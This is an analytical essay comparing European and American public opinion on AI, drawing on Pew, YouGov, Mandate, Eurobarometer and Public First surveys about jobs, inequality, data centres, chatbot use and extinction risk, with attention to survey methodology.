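But the question measures only how much people think they have heard. A German who has read dozens of articles about pupils cheating with chatbots, and nothing else about AI, can truthfully answer "a lot". The answers are good evidence that people in Germany and France have noticed AI, but not that people there or in the United States know how fast it is improving.

A country's awareness of AI also doesn't predict how concerned its people are. In 2025, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States were within five points of one another on awareness but as much as 21 points apart on concern. Greece combined low awareness with high concern. Within many countries, however, people who have heard a lot about AI feel better about it, as the German figures for 2026 illustrate. Young and better-educated people are more likely to have heard a lot, and in many countries they were less concerned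 anyway, so this pattern doesn't show that information reduces concern.

### Jobs

In 2026 Pew also asked whether AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference over the next 20 years. In the United States 71 per cent expected fewer. This was the third-highest share of the 37 countries, behind South Korea and Australia at 76 per cent each, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026). No European country surveyed was more pessimistic about jobs than the United States. The median for high-income countries was 55 per cent, but that group also includes Japan, Chile and Singapore, so it is only a rough guide to Europe.

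Europeans were less pessimistic than Americans about AI's effect on jobs, but they still expected losses more often than gains. The same was true in 34 of the 37 countries surveyed, and TechSpot names the exceptions as Nigeria, Thailand and the Philippines. In Hungary, 444.hu reports, 50 per cent expected fewer jobs, 17 per cent expected little change, 6 per cent expected more, and over a quarter were unsure. Among Hungarians who gave an answer, about 68 per cent expected fewer jobs, so indecision explains much of the gap between Hungary's 50 per cent and the American 71. YouGov, which worded the question differently, also found that majorities in most of its nine countries thought AI would destroy more jobs than it created.

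People who expect AI to take jobs are not always concerned about AI. This is clearest in South Korea, where 76 per cent expected fewer jobs but fewer than one in five were mainly concerned. In Greece, Italy, Poland and the United States, general concern was high and large shares were also worried about jobs. In many countries, people who have heard a lot about AI feel better about it than others do, but in about half of the countries they are also more likely to expect job losses. This is partly because people who have heard little about AI tend to answer "not sure".

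Younger people were more pessimistic than older people about AI's effect on jobs in 13 countries, including France and Sweden. In the United States, large majorities of every age group expected job losses, and the age gap came from people over 65, who were less likely to expect them. In France, women were 10 percentage points more likely than men to expect fewer jobs.

This question is a poor test of who understands AI better, even though it comes closest to a forecast. Someone who expects her firm to need two fewer clerks and someone who expects mass unemployment would both answer "fewer jobs". The 20-year horizon also includes the whole period in which Negele and colleagues think AGI could plausibly arrive, so an answer doesn't show whether someone expects upheaval in 2028 or in 2045. No forecast is settled enough to show that the Americans are right and the more hesitant Hungarians are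 wrong.

Answers can also be compared over time only for the United States, because Pew had not asked about jobs in the other countries before. The American share was 64 per cent in 2024 and has since risen by 7 points, with the largest increase among people aged 18 to 34. General concern about AI in the country, by contrast, barely changed over the past year.

### Inequality

In 2026, 46 per cent of Americans expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor, against a median of 35 per cent in high-income countries. About four in ten or more people agreed in countries including Greece, South Korea, Australia and Canada. In Hungary only a quarter did, while 31 per cent expected no great change and 40 per cent were unsure. Germany also had a large undecided group, even though many people there say they have heard a lot about AI.

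Few people expect AI to make societies more equal. The share who do was below 10 per cent in 29 of the 37 countries surveyed and never exceeded a quarter.

Opinion on whether AI will increase inequality follows political lines far more in the United States than in most other countries. American liberals were 31 percentage points more likely than conservatives to expect greater inequality, one of the widest such gaps Pew measured. The left was more likely than the right to expect this in only eight of the 28 countries where Pew recorded ideology. Younger Americans were also more likely to expect it, at 56 per cent of those under 35 compared with 38 per cent of those aged 50 and over. Poland had a similar age divide, but in Italy and Hungary older people were more pessimistic.

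### Eurobarometer, and questions with no transatlantic counterpart

Eurobarometer, the European Commission's polling series in EU member states, has asked more directly about AI at work than Pew has. In one result that the press often quotes, 66 per cent of respondents expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates. In another, 62 per cent viewed AI at work favourably. Press reports mix figures from different editions of the survey, so neither figure should be compared with Pew's 2026 results unless its field date is known.

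The two answers are compatible. A nurse may be glad that software writes up her notes and still expect hospitals to employ fewer secretaries. If both figures came from the same respondents, at least 28 per cent of them would hold both opinions. But the figures come from different editions of the survey, so this overlap cannot be calculated. Together, the 62 and 66 per cent may reflect a change of mood, mixed feelings or neither.

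The 66 per cent also cannot be compared directly with the 71 per cent of Americans who expect fewer jobs, because Pew asked about the next 20 years and offered "not sure" as an answer, and because Eurobarometer covers the EU but not Britain or the United States. The more positive result, 62 per cent, has no American counterpart either, so it may be higher or lower than the American figure would be. *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission has also found among younger workers the fear that Pew found in America. This agrees with Pew's results for Sweden and Poland, but does not show how strong the fear is on each side of the Atlantic.

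Some American results also lack a European equivalent. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 American adults, found that about half used chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and that 38 per cent of employed adults used them for tasks at work. Wider use had not made people more hopeful, and more Americans expected AI to have a negative effect than a positive one, both on society and on themselves. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) found that young adults were the most likely to expect both kinds of harm, although they had also heard the most about AI.

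The British research firm Public First tried to measure how much AI matters to people compared with their other worries, which none of these questions do. It asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about their top concerns for the next five years. Just over a third included the development of AI, more than included immigration or energy security (GZERO Media, 2026). The survey covered Britain, France, Germany, Poland and the United States, but the figure pools all 15 countries, including India and Nigeria, so it can't be used to compare Europeans with Americans.

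The most regrettable gap concerns the speed of AI. In Pew's February survey, majorities of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly. That answer is more relevant to the debate about Europe's understanding than the concerned-or-excited question, because anyone who gives it must have noticed that AI is advancing. But the survey covered only Americans, so it does not show whether Germans are calmer because they find the pace acceptable or because they have not noticed it.

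## Why European and American answers differ

Commentators have suggested that Americans view AI more negatively than most Europeans do because of data centres, job cuts, party politics, personal use of AI, how much people have heard about it, and how far they expect regulation to protect them. Polls can test at least part of each explanation. The claim that Europe does not understand AI is weaker if Europeans are calm because they have experience with it, and stronger if they are calm because they have never encountered it.

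### The Mandate survey

Much of the recent debate draws on a survey by the polling company Mandate of nearly 14,000 people in the United States, Britain and seven continental European countries. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) reports that 50 per cent of Americans and 46 per cent of Britons thought AI was already having a negative effect on society, compared with 35 per cent of continental Europeans.

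Dessewffy also co-wrote a Hungarian account of the results, dated 5 August 2026. His English article gives the percentages but not the exact wording of the questions or how Mandate recruited people. If the nine samples were random and equal in size, each would have about 1,550 people, and two countries would need to differ by about 3.5 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The four-point gap between Americans and Britons is just above that threshold, and the 11-point gap between Britons and continental Europeans is well above it, though the continental figure is an average of seven countries and may hide large differences among them.

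An earlier poll, YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* (August 2025), supports the general pattern. YouGov asked the same questions in nine countries. The share of people who expected AI to bring more benefits than drawbacks was 49 per cent in Spain and 42 per cent in Denmark, but only 25 to 28 per cent in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia.

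In five of Mandate's continental countries, many people gave a neutral answer or "don't know" when asked about AI's merits: 45 per cent in Hungary and Italy, 44 in France, 43 in Poland and 41 in Germany. Dessewffy concludes that Americans and Britons have made up their minds about AI and continental Europeans have not. But he gives no figure for undecided Americans or Britons to compare with these. YouGov's figures suggest a small difference, with 36 or 37 per cent of Americans and Britons holding neither a positive nor a negative view, compared with 42 per cent of Spaniards.

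Americans also look less decided when a poll offers a middle answer. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that a majority called AI's impact on society today mixed, while 35 per cent called it negative and 10 per cent positive. That 35 per cent matches Mandate's figure for continental Europe, but the two polls offered different answer choices, so the differences Mandate found between countries are more reliable than its percentages for each one.

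In all nine countries, men were more positive about AI than women. Dessewffy suggests one reason may be deepfakes and AI-fuelled harassment, whose victims are mostly women. This gender gap cannot explain why the countries differ, since each has about as many men as women.

### Data centres and the AI industry

Dessewffy's first explanation for the gap is that Europeans are more distant from AI development. Europe does not lead the race to build frontier AI, and it has seen much less local opposition than the United States to data centres, which house the computers that run AI models. In the Mandate survey, 63 per cent of Americans said that a data centre next door would be bad news, compared with roughly 21 to 32 per cent in the European countries.

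Public opposition in the United States has stalled or blocked more than $100 billion in data-centre projects, according to the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor*. This opposition grew quickly in 2026. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* found that the share of Americans opposed to a data centre near their home rose by 12 points in four months, to 61 per cent.

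Americans' opinion of AI did not worsen as opposition to data centres surged, which suggests that data centres were not turning them against AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys found that 42 per cent expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade in the spring, and 39 per cent did in the summer, a difference small enough to be chance. Four months may be too short for one attitude to influence the other, but general concern about AI had already reached its present level in 2023, three years before the surge.

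People's views of AI may shape their views of data centres, rather than the reverse. Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) reports that people who believe AI is bad for society are considerably more opposed to data centres. Opponents also have reasons unrelated to AI, mainly the water and other resources that data centres use, so someone can oppose a data centre without having an opinion about AI.

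Countries outside this comparison do not fit the explanation well either. Canada and Australia are not home to the leading AI companies, yet both YouGov and Ipsos find Canadians and Australians about as gloomy as Americans. South Korea makes many of the memory chips that AI data centres need, yet Pew Research Center found that only 16 per cent of South Koreans were mainly concerned about AI in 2025, the lowest share in the survey.

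Ireland is a test case within Europe because American technology companies have built many data centres there. The Irish Farmers Journal's *Irish people want data centres powered by renewables* reports a poll of 1,000 people, most of whom worried about how new data centres would affect local water supplies. Yet in Gallup's survey, the Irish were no more worried about AI itself than the British or the Dutch.

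Europeans are not keen on data centres either. Public First asked people in 15 countries whether they supported building more of them, without specifying that any would be nearby. According to TechInformed's *U.S. citizens most opposed to data centers, poll finds*, 26 per cent of Americans did, compared with roughly a third of people in Britain, Germany and France. That gap is much smaller than Mandate's. In a poll for the campaign group Beyond Fossil Fuels, only 4 per cent of Europeans said they would give data centres first priority in an energy shortage (*Summary of data centre polling in Europe, October 2025*, 2025).

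The evidence shows that Americans object more than Europeans to living near a data centre. The claim that this explains their view of AI is conjecture, and the timing counts against it.

### Job cuts blamed on AI

Dessewffy also argues that the wave of job losses attributed to AI has not yet begun in Europe. He gives no layoff figures for Europe or the United States, so this premise is uncertain. Polls can still check one consequence of it, because people who see others around them lose jobs to AI should be more afraid of losing their own.

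Americans do not show this fear about the jobs they hold now. YouGov found that between 16 and 27 per cent of workers in each of the nine countries it surveyed worried about AI's effect on their current job, with English-speaking countries spread across that range. Ipsos found that American workers were less likely than people worldwide to expect AI to replace them personally, although most Americans expected it to harm the job market.

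Worry about future careers does follow the expected pattern. In YouGov's survey, 33 to 36 per cent of people in the English-speaking countries were worried, compared with 21 to 28 per cent in the other five. Among those under 30, the ranges were 40 to 49 per cent and 23 to 38 per cent. Pew Research Center also found that the share of Americans under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 to 73 per cent in two years. These figures are the best evidence for the explanation, because young people looking for a first job would be among the first to notice if companies hired fewer beginners.

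Britain is harder to explain. YouGov asked about AI's effect so far on job security and subtracted negative answers from positive ones. Britain scored −56, the lowest of the nine countries, while Italy scored +6 and Spain +10. If few Europeans have lost jobs to AI, Britons must have formed this opinion from something other than layoffs around them. Alternatively, the British labour market may have changed in ways that Dessewffy's claim about Europe does not capture.

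American opinion about jobs also depends on party. According to Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), the share of Democrats who expect fewer jobs rose from 58 per cent in 2024 to 75 per cent in 2026, while the share of Republicans went from 70 to 68 per cent. Democrats and Republicans do different work in different places, but AI's effect on their jobs is unlikely to have differed enough to explain why the share rose only among Democrats.

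### Party politics

AI became an issue in the American midterm elections of 2026, and one might suspect that partisan argument has made Americans unusually worried. Pew's figures for the share of people who are more concerned than excited make it possible to check this:

| Year | All Americans | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 31 |
| 2022 | 38 | 45 | 31 |
| 2023 | 52 | 59 | 46 |
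| 2024 | 51 | 55 | 46 |
| 2025 | 50 | 50 | 51 |
| 2026 | 52 | 49 | 56 |

Concern jumped between 2022 and 2023 by about the same amount in both parties. After that, Democrats became more worried and Republicans less, and the two changes nearly cancelled out. Most of the change came from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45 per cent in 2023 to 63 per cent in 2026, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points.

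Party politics has therefore had far more effect on which Americans are worried than on how many are. In 2025 Republicans and Democrats were equally likely to be worried, and the share of Americans who were worried was still 21 points higher than the share of Germans. Even if all Americans had felt as Republicans did in 2026, worry would still have been more common in the United States than in Poland, the Netherlands, Sweden and Hungary.

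Politics does help explain a narrower difference. In the Mandate survey, majorities of progressive voters in the United States and Britain, up to 57 per cent, saw AI as harmful. Comparable voters in Hungary, Poland and Spain mostly gave positive or neutral answers. Dessewffy concludes that hostility to AI on the left is Anglo-American, and Pew's 2026 figures fit his description of the United States. But this hostility is new. As recently as 2024, American Democrats were less worried than Republicans, so left-wing opinion in Spain or Poland may also change.

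### How much people and companies use AI

Familiarity with AI might make people less worried about it. The Mandate survey seems to support this, because 65 per cent of Spaniards used a chatbot every week, compared with 47 per cent of Americans and 37 per cent of Britons. But Americans used chatbots more than Britons did and were, if anything, slightly more negative. Attitudes could also affect use, since people who dislike AI have a reason to avoid it. Dessewffy reads low use in Britain and the United States as a sign of scepticism.

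Mandate's figure of 47 per cent weekly users in the United States looks high. In February 2026, Pew Research Center found that 51 per cent of American adults did not use chatbots, 24 per cent used them daily and 25 per cent used them several times a week or less. To match Mandate's figure, nearly everyone in that last group would have to use one at least once a week. Use may have grown between the two surveys, or Mandate may have reached too many people who spend a lot of time online. If it recruited in the same way everywhere, its Spanish figure may be too high as well.

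Other surveys measure different things. For example, CEDMO, a Central European research network that studies disinformation, reports how many people in several European countries have ever tried ChatGPT.

| Survey | Where | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate, 2026 | United States, Britain, Spain | Uses an AI chatbot weekly | 47, 37 and 65 per cent |
| Pew, February 2026 | United States | Uses AI chatbots at all | 49 per cent |
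| YouGov, August 2025 | Nine countries | Has ever used AI for leisure or personal reasons | 54 to 71 per cent |
| YouGov, August 2025 | Workers and students in the same countries | Has ever used AI for work or study | 54 to 71 per cent |
| CEDMO | Several European countries | Has ever tried ChatGPT | 63 per cent |

CEDMO's 63 per cent includes people who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and never returned, while Pew's 49 per cent excludes them, so the two figures do not show that Europeans use AI more than Americans. The word "use" is also ambiguous. YouGov's *Public adoption, sentiment, feelings and regulatory demands on AI*, which surveyed almost 25,000 people in 12 countries, notes that many people do not use AI services intentionally, so someone who reads an AI summary above her search results may truthfully say that she never uses AI.

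YouGov's August 2025 survey allows a fairer comparison because Europeans and Americans answered the same questions. Across the nine countries, daily personal use ranged only from 11 to 19 per cent, and daily use for work or study from 13 to 22 per cent. Differences this small can explain little of why Spaniards were nearly twice as likely as Americans to expect more benefits than drawbacks.

Official statistics on companies are also hard to compare. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, conducts a yearly survey of companies with at least ten employees and asks about a list of AI technologies. The US Census Bureau surveys companies every two weeks, includes the smallest employers and asks about recent use. Small companies tend to adopt new technology later, so the percentage of companies using AI could be lower in the US survey even if companies of the same size used it equally in both places.

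People's attitudes to AI may depend more on whether it benefits them than on how often they use it. Ipsos found that 49 per cent of American workers said AI had saved them time, compared with an average of 62 per cent across 32 countries. That is consistent with American wariness of AI, but the average includes many countries outside Europe, and workers who dislike AI may also be less willing to credit it with any benefit.

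### Why awareness seems to work both ways

Two of Pew's findings appear to conflict. Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) reports that people who have heard a lot about AI tend to feel better about it. In Germany, 26 per cent of them were mainly concerned, against 41 per cent of other people, and 15 per cent were mainly excited, against 8 per cent. Yet people in richer countries, where awareness is higher, are more likely to expect AI to destroy jobs.

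Southern (2026), in *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*, gives the correlations between countries. The correlation of GDP per person with awareness is 0.74, and with the expectation of fewer jobs it is 0.60. It is tempting to conclude that learning about AI makes people pessimistic. That would be an example of the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that a pattern between groups also holds between the individuals in them. Two invented countries show how it can go wrong:

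| | Have heard a lot about AI | Concerned, among those who have | Concerned, among everyone else | Concerned overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 50% | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Country B | 20% | 10% | 30% | 26% |

In both countries, people who have heard a lot about AI are 20 percentage points less likely to be concerned than people who have not. Yet country A has more of these people and is also more concerned overall. Something else about country A makes people there more worried, whether or not they have heard much about AI. A researcher who saw only the first and last columns would wrongly conclude that awareness increases concern.

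The two correlations do not even prove that countries with higher awareness expect more job losses. When two quantities are each correlated with a third, the correlation between them can still take a wide range of values. For 0.74 and 0.60, the limits are:

0.74 × 0.60 ± √((1 − 0.74²) × (1 − 0.60²)) ≈ 0.44 ± 0.54

The correlation between awareness and job pessimism could therefore be anywhere from about −0.09 to 0.98. A strong positive link is possible, but Pew would have to calculate the correlation directly from the national results to confirm it. Singapore is an outlier on job losses, even though it is one of the richest countries in the survey and 53 per cent of its people have heard a lot about AI (Pew Research Center).

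Pew's two findings also concern different opinions. The German figures measure general concern, which Pew says is much less closely related to GDP than job expectations are. On jobs, the pattern among individuals matches the pattern across countries, since in about half the countries people who have heard a lot about AI are more likely to expect job losses.

Uncertainty explains a small part of the difference between high-income and middle-income countries. A median of 55 per cent in high-income countries expect fewer jobs, compared with 36 per cent in middle-income countries, where more people are unsure. Excluding those who are unsure raises these figures to about 71 and 55 per cent, so the gap shrinks only from 19 points to 16. This calculation is rough because it uses medians.

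Differences in awareness do not explain the gap in concern between Europeans and Americans. In 2025, awareness was only four points higher in Germany than in the United States. If people who have heard a lot about AI are 15 points less likely to be concerned, as in the German data, that difference would account for only 0.6 points of the 21-point gap.

### Confidence that regulation protects people

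Europeans may worry less because they expect the law to deal with AI's dangers. The EU has the AI Act, and neither Britain nor the United States has a comparable general law, which fits the division in Mandate between continental Europe and the other two countries. But the AI Act also applies in Italy and Greece, where people are about as concerned as Americans in Pew's survey. Concern also rose in Sweden, Poland, the Netherlands and Hungary after the EU adopted the law.

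Most Americans want more regulation. In the Annenberg surveys, 65 per cent said in early 2026 that the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 68 per cent said so in the summer. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents agreed in the earlier survey. Weak regulation may worry people, but people who are worried for other reasons will also want more regulation.

Across world regions, trust and optimism go together. Stanford HAI reports that Southeast Asian countries are consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it. North America and Europe both have lower expectations and more scepticism, so the pattern does little to explain why they differ from each other. Ipsos blames the American mood on distrust that goes well beyond AI, including a belief that the economy is "rigged for the rich and powerful". This is a plausible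 interpretation, but a better test would compare people who trust their regulators with people in the same country who do not.

### Have calmer Europeans simply not met AI yet?

Dessewffy suggests that people may find a technology easier to embrace while its downsides are still largely hypothetical. Polls contradict the stronger claim that calmer Europeans have hardly encountered AI. Spaniards were the most positive about AI in YouGov's survey and used chatbots heavily in Mandate's, although using a chatbot does not show that they know how fast AI is improving. In Germany, the people who had heard least about AI were the most concerned, but only 41 per cent of them were mainly concerned, compared with 52 per cent of all Americans.

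Changes over time do not support it either. Between 2025 and 2026, awareness rose by 10 points in Britain without a clear rise in concern. In Hungary both rose, but apparently among different age groups. The share of young Hungarians who had heard a lot about AI rose by 19 points, while Pew reports growing concern among Hungarians aged 50 and over.

The weaker version, that Europeans have encountered AI but not yet its downsides, may still be true. Sweden's sudden rise in concern is consistent with it, but a single year of change could have many other explanations. Comparable records of layoffs and data-centre construction in European regions would allow a proper test. If Dessewffy is right, concern should rise first where employers cut jobs because of AI or companies build data centres.

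## Extreme risk, a pause in development, and trust in regulators

People who are happy with their chatbots may still think that a much more capable model could one day kill them. In September 2026, Public First asked people in six countries about that possibility in a poll for the news organisation POLITICO. The British and the French are calmer than Americans about AI in daily life, but they were about as fearful of the worst case.

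### The six-country poll of September 2026

Public First surveyed more than 2,000 adults online in each of the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain between 13 and 15 September. Between 55 and 65 per cent in each country rated the risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity as "moderate", "significant" or "almost certain". According to Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité*, only the Germans and the Spanish were clearly less likely to give one of these answers.

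A second question, as described in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), offered two positions. One was that AI is "good enough" and development should pause to reduce the risks, and the other was that development should continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. Support for a pause ranged from 45 per cent in Germany to 51 per cent in Britain, and support for continuing ranged from 31 to 40 per cent.

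The American and French answers were strikingly similar (rounded percentages):

| | United States | France |
|---|---|---|
| AI is almost certain to destroy humanity | 17 | 12 |
| The risk is significant | 20 | 24 |
| The risk is moderate | 26 | 27 |
| The risk is very low, or no opinion | 30 | 31 |
| There is no risk | 7 | 6 |
| Pause development | 48 | 48 |
| Continue development | 31 | 33 |
| No opinion on a pause | 22 | 18 |
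| AI staff who warn of extinction believe what they say | about 50 | 49 |
| Their warnings are marketing | 26 | 25 |

In Pew's 2025 survey, Americans were 15 points more likely than the French to be mainly concerned about AI in daily life. In POLITICO's survey, the two countries were only one point apart on the destruction of humanity. Some of the difference between these gaps may come from the method, since everyone answered POLITICO's questions online, and some from the roughly 17 months between the surveys. But dismissing the worst case can hardly be the reason the French are calmer about daily life. Germans, by contrast, were less worried than Americans in both surveys.

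Britain and Germany clearly differ on a pause, but the American figure is about three points from each, and gaps that small could be due to chance. The poll therefore provides no evidence that Europeans as a whole favour a pause more or less than Americans do.

News reports sometimes made the result sound stronger than it was. The Romanian outlet Digi24 wrote that a majority of adults in the United States, Canada and Europe wanted a pause. The Greek version of the same POLITICO article, topontiki.gr's *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026), refers to "relative majorities", meaning that more people chose a pause than chose to continue. Only the Greek wording fits the numbers, because even Britain's 51 per cent is within the margin of error of 50 per cent.

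### Party differences and the fear of falling behind

Americans differed by party, though less than their politicians did. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 70 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 60 per cent of Donald Trump's voters. In each group, 17 per cent thought it almost certain, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Harris voters favoured a pause in AI development by 58 to 28 per cent, while Trump voters were almost evenly split, at 44 to 40.

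French voters were less divided. According to Clubic, 56 per cent of people who intended to vote for the left-wing Nouveau Front populaire supported a pause, as did 51 per cent of those backing the centrist Ensemble and 48 per cent of those backing the far-right Rassemblement national. That 8-point range is about half the gap between Harris and Trump voters.

Public First also asked whether people would accept their country falling behind others in AI if this made AI development safer and more responsible. In Britain and Canada, 53 per cent would. In France, 43 per cent would accept it, while 40 per cent preferred to take risks to stay in the race. That preference was more common among French men (50 per cent) than women (31 per cent). In the United States, nearly half of Trump voters said the country should not fall behind, even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

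These answers are harder to compare across countries than the ones about a pause, because Americans who accept falling behind would give up a lead, while Germans would give up little that Germany has now. The French, who have the EU's best-known developer in Mistral and so had something to lose, were more reluctant to fall behind than the British. Hopes that AI would make Europe rich do not explain their reluctance, since in a YouGov survey of several European countries, France was the only one where more people expected AI to harm the European economy (36 per cent) than to help it (22 per cent).

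### What the answers measure

The poll took place at an unusually alarming time. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in protest at AI development he considered out of control. Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. Public First began its interviews the next day. Trump called the extinction risk a hoax on 14 September, while the interviews were under way, and this may have influenced some of his voters.

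Among people who had just heard these warnings, poll answers partly reflected whether they believed them. Believing them is not foolish when they come from people who build the technology, but an answer from that week is weak evidence of what the same person would have said in a month when such warnings weren't in the news.

The risk scale was also vague. It gave no probabilities or dates, so one person may call a 1 per cent chance "moderate" because everyone would die, while another would reserve the word for 30 per cent. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Someone who agreed with him would probably have answered "moderate" or "significant". The 17 per cent of Americans who chose "almost certain" were much more pessimistic than that, unless they were thinking of a more distant future.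 A few may have clicked the first answer without thinking, so the share who saw at least a moderate risk is more reliable than the share who chose "almost certain".

POLITICO's question offered only two positions, so people who wanted slower development or stricter rules had to pick the nearer one or give no opinion. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports from the same month that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not to stop it. Some of POLITICO's 48 per cent may therefore want less than a full pause. In a differently worded 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, just under two-thirds of Americans supported an immediate pause until developers prove that the technology is safe. That condition probably made the pause easier to accept.

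LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports a September poll by Opinium that offered people in Britain a more detailed set of answers. In that poll, 37 per cent wanted to pause the most powerful AI until stronger safeguards were in place, and 18 per cent wanted to stop its development altogether. The total of 55 per cent is close to the 51 per cent in POLITICO's poll, so the British result does not seem to depend much on the forced choice. However, the Opinium poll was also taken in the weeks of the warnings.

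Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the American think tank Abundance Institute, saw the poll as evidence of a classic technology panic, with few harms today and much fear of the future. He noted that at least a third of respondents in every country except Spain rarely or never used AI, and predicted that people would become less afraid as they used it more.

The French results do not support this prediction. Only 5 per cent of French people aged 18 to 24 never used AI, compared with 22 per cent of all French adults. Yet 55 per cent of this age group wanted a pause, the highest share of any age group. The sample probably included only about 200 people of this age, so the difference from the national figure of 48 per cent could be due to chance. Young people may also have other reasons for wanting a pause, such as worry about finding a first job. Still, if using AI made people want development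 to continue, this group should have been among the least likely to want a pause.

People also learn very little from using a chatbot about whether a future model could escape human control. Someone who has never used a chatbot can reasonably rely on what specialists say about that question.

Believing in extreme risk also does not mean that people act on it. *NEW POLL* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered American voters between 29 May and 3 June. It found that 27 per cent thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but did not name AI, which is more than nine in ten of those who expected it. They may think extinction is far off, doubt that politicians can prevent it, or use "likely" more loosely in a survey than they would elsewhere.

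### Whether the fear outlasts the news

Since the September poll was so close to the warnings, older surveys are a useful check. In the United States, they show that much of the fear already existed. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023, three years before Coxon resigned, 45 per cent of conservatives and 42 per cent of liberals were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity. By 2026, the share had risen to 61 per cent among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44 per cent. In Pew's figures on general concern, the growth has also been on the left.

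Most Americans already thought AI was moving too quickly before the September news. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71 per cent said so in a May poll by the Economist and YouGov. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64 per cent said AI was moving too fast, 27 per cent about right and 8 per cent too slow. Both polls found a clear majority, but because pollsters use different methods, the lower October figure does not show that concern had eased.

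*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September, found a higher number, with 73 per cent of Americans concerned about a potential threat from AI to human survival. People can be concerned about a threat because they think it is likely, or because they think it is unlikely but would be terrible, so the 73 per cent does not show how many Americans think the threat is likely. In the same poll, Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans.

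The longest-running evidence in Britain comes from YouGov, which had spent six years tracking the share of Britons who named AI as a top threat to human survival. *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) records a sudden rise in that share. The rise followed the arrival of ChatGPT and a public statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests that news about AI can change these answers.

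News coverage of extinction risk has less effect on what people think of first when AI comes up. Extinction was again in the headlines when Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety later in 2023. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* found that only 18 per cent of Britons thought first of risks to humanity's survival, while half thought of AI's impact on everyday life, such as jobs. Both shares were essentially unchanged from YouGov's previous survey.

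British unease was also widespread in the months before September 2026. King's College London presented a study in May based on a representative sample of 2,000 members of the public. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports that 41 per cent of them said they were afraid of AI and 48 per cent would rather avoid it. In June, Britain's statistics office found that 38 per cent of adults thought AI brought more risks than benefits, 13 per cent thought it brought more benefits than risks, and 43 per cent thought the two were equal (ONS, 2026). These questions were not about extinction, so the answers show that many people in Britain worry about AI but not whether they worry about extinction.

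After the September warnings, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported that worry had risen further. Opinium found that almost one in four Britons said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the warnings, though the great majority of them had only cut down. A later YouGov survey, *Britons are concerned about AI*, reported that concerns centred on privacy and trust, and half of Britons were still using AI every week. This looks like the pattern of 2023, when extinction was a prominent concern while it was in the news and more ordinary problems were prominent afterwards. To be sure, pollsters would need to repeat POLITICO's questions after several months with little such news.

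There is less evidence for continental Europe. The best indication is Public First's 15-country survey, published in June. Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* that loss of human control was among the most common fears, along with job losses and misuse, and that many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control". These respondents had the idea three months before the September warnings, but the pooled results do not show how many of them were French or German.

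### What people know about the frontier

Few polls test knowledge of advanced AI. A question in the 15-country survey about which country leads in AI "capability and innovation" is a partial exception. *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (Constantin, 2026) reports that clear majorities in 11 of the 15 countries, including Britain, France and Canada, put China ahead of the United States.

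This is wrong if judged by each country's best models. Constantin cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had shrunk to a few percentage points on demanding benchmarks, though the American models were still ahead. A gap of a few points can also be larger than it sounds. If one model solves 94 per cent of a set of problems and another solves 90, the weaker one fails on 10 per cent rather than 6, and its developer may need months to catch up.

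But respondents may have taken "capability and innovation" to mean factory robots, the number of engineers, or cheap models that anyone can download, rather than the best model, and they could correctly put China first on some of these. Constantin suggests that the public had been influenced by headlines about capable, inexpensive Chinese models. If so, people had noticed a real change but overestimated how far it had gone.

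This is poor evidence that Europeans in particular fail to understand AI, since Canadians and the public in most of the other countries surveyed made the same judgement. But it does suggest that many Europeans who say they have heard a lot about AI could not name its leading developers. The British were the keenest on a pause of the six publics in POLITICO's poll, and a majority of them accepted falling behind, even though people who mistakenly believe that China is ahead might be expected to oppose a pause for fear of losing more ground.

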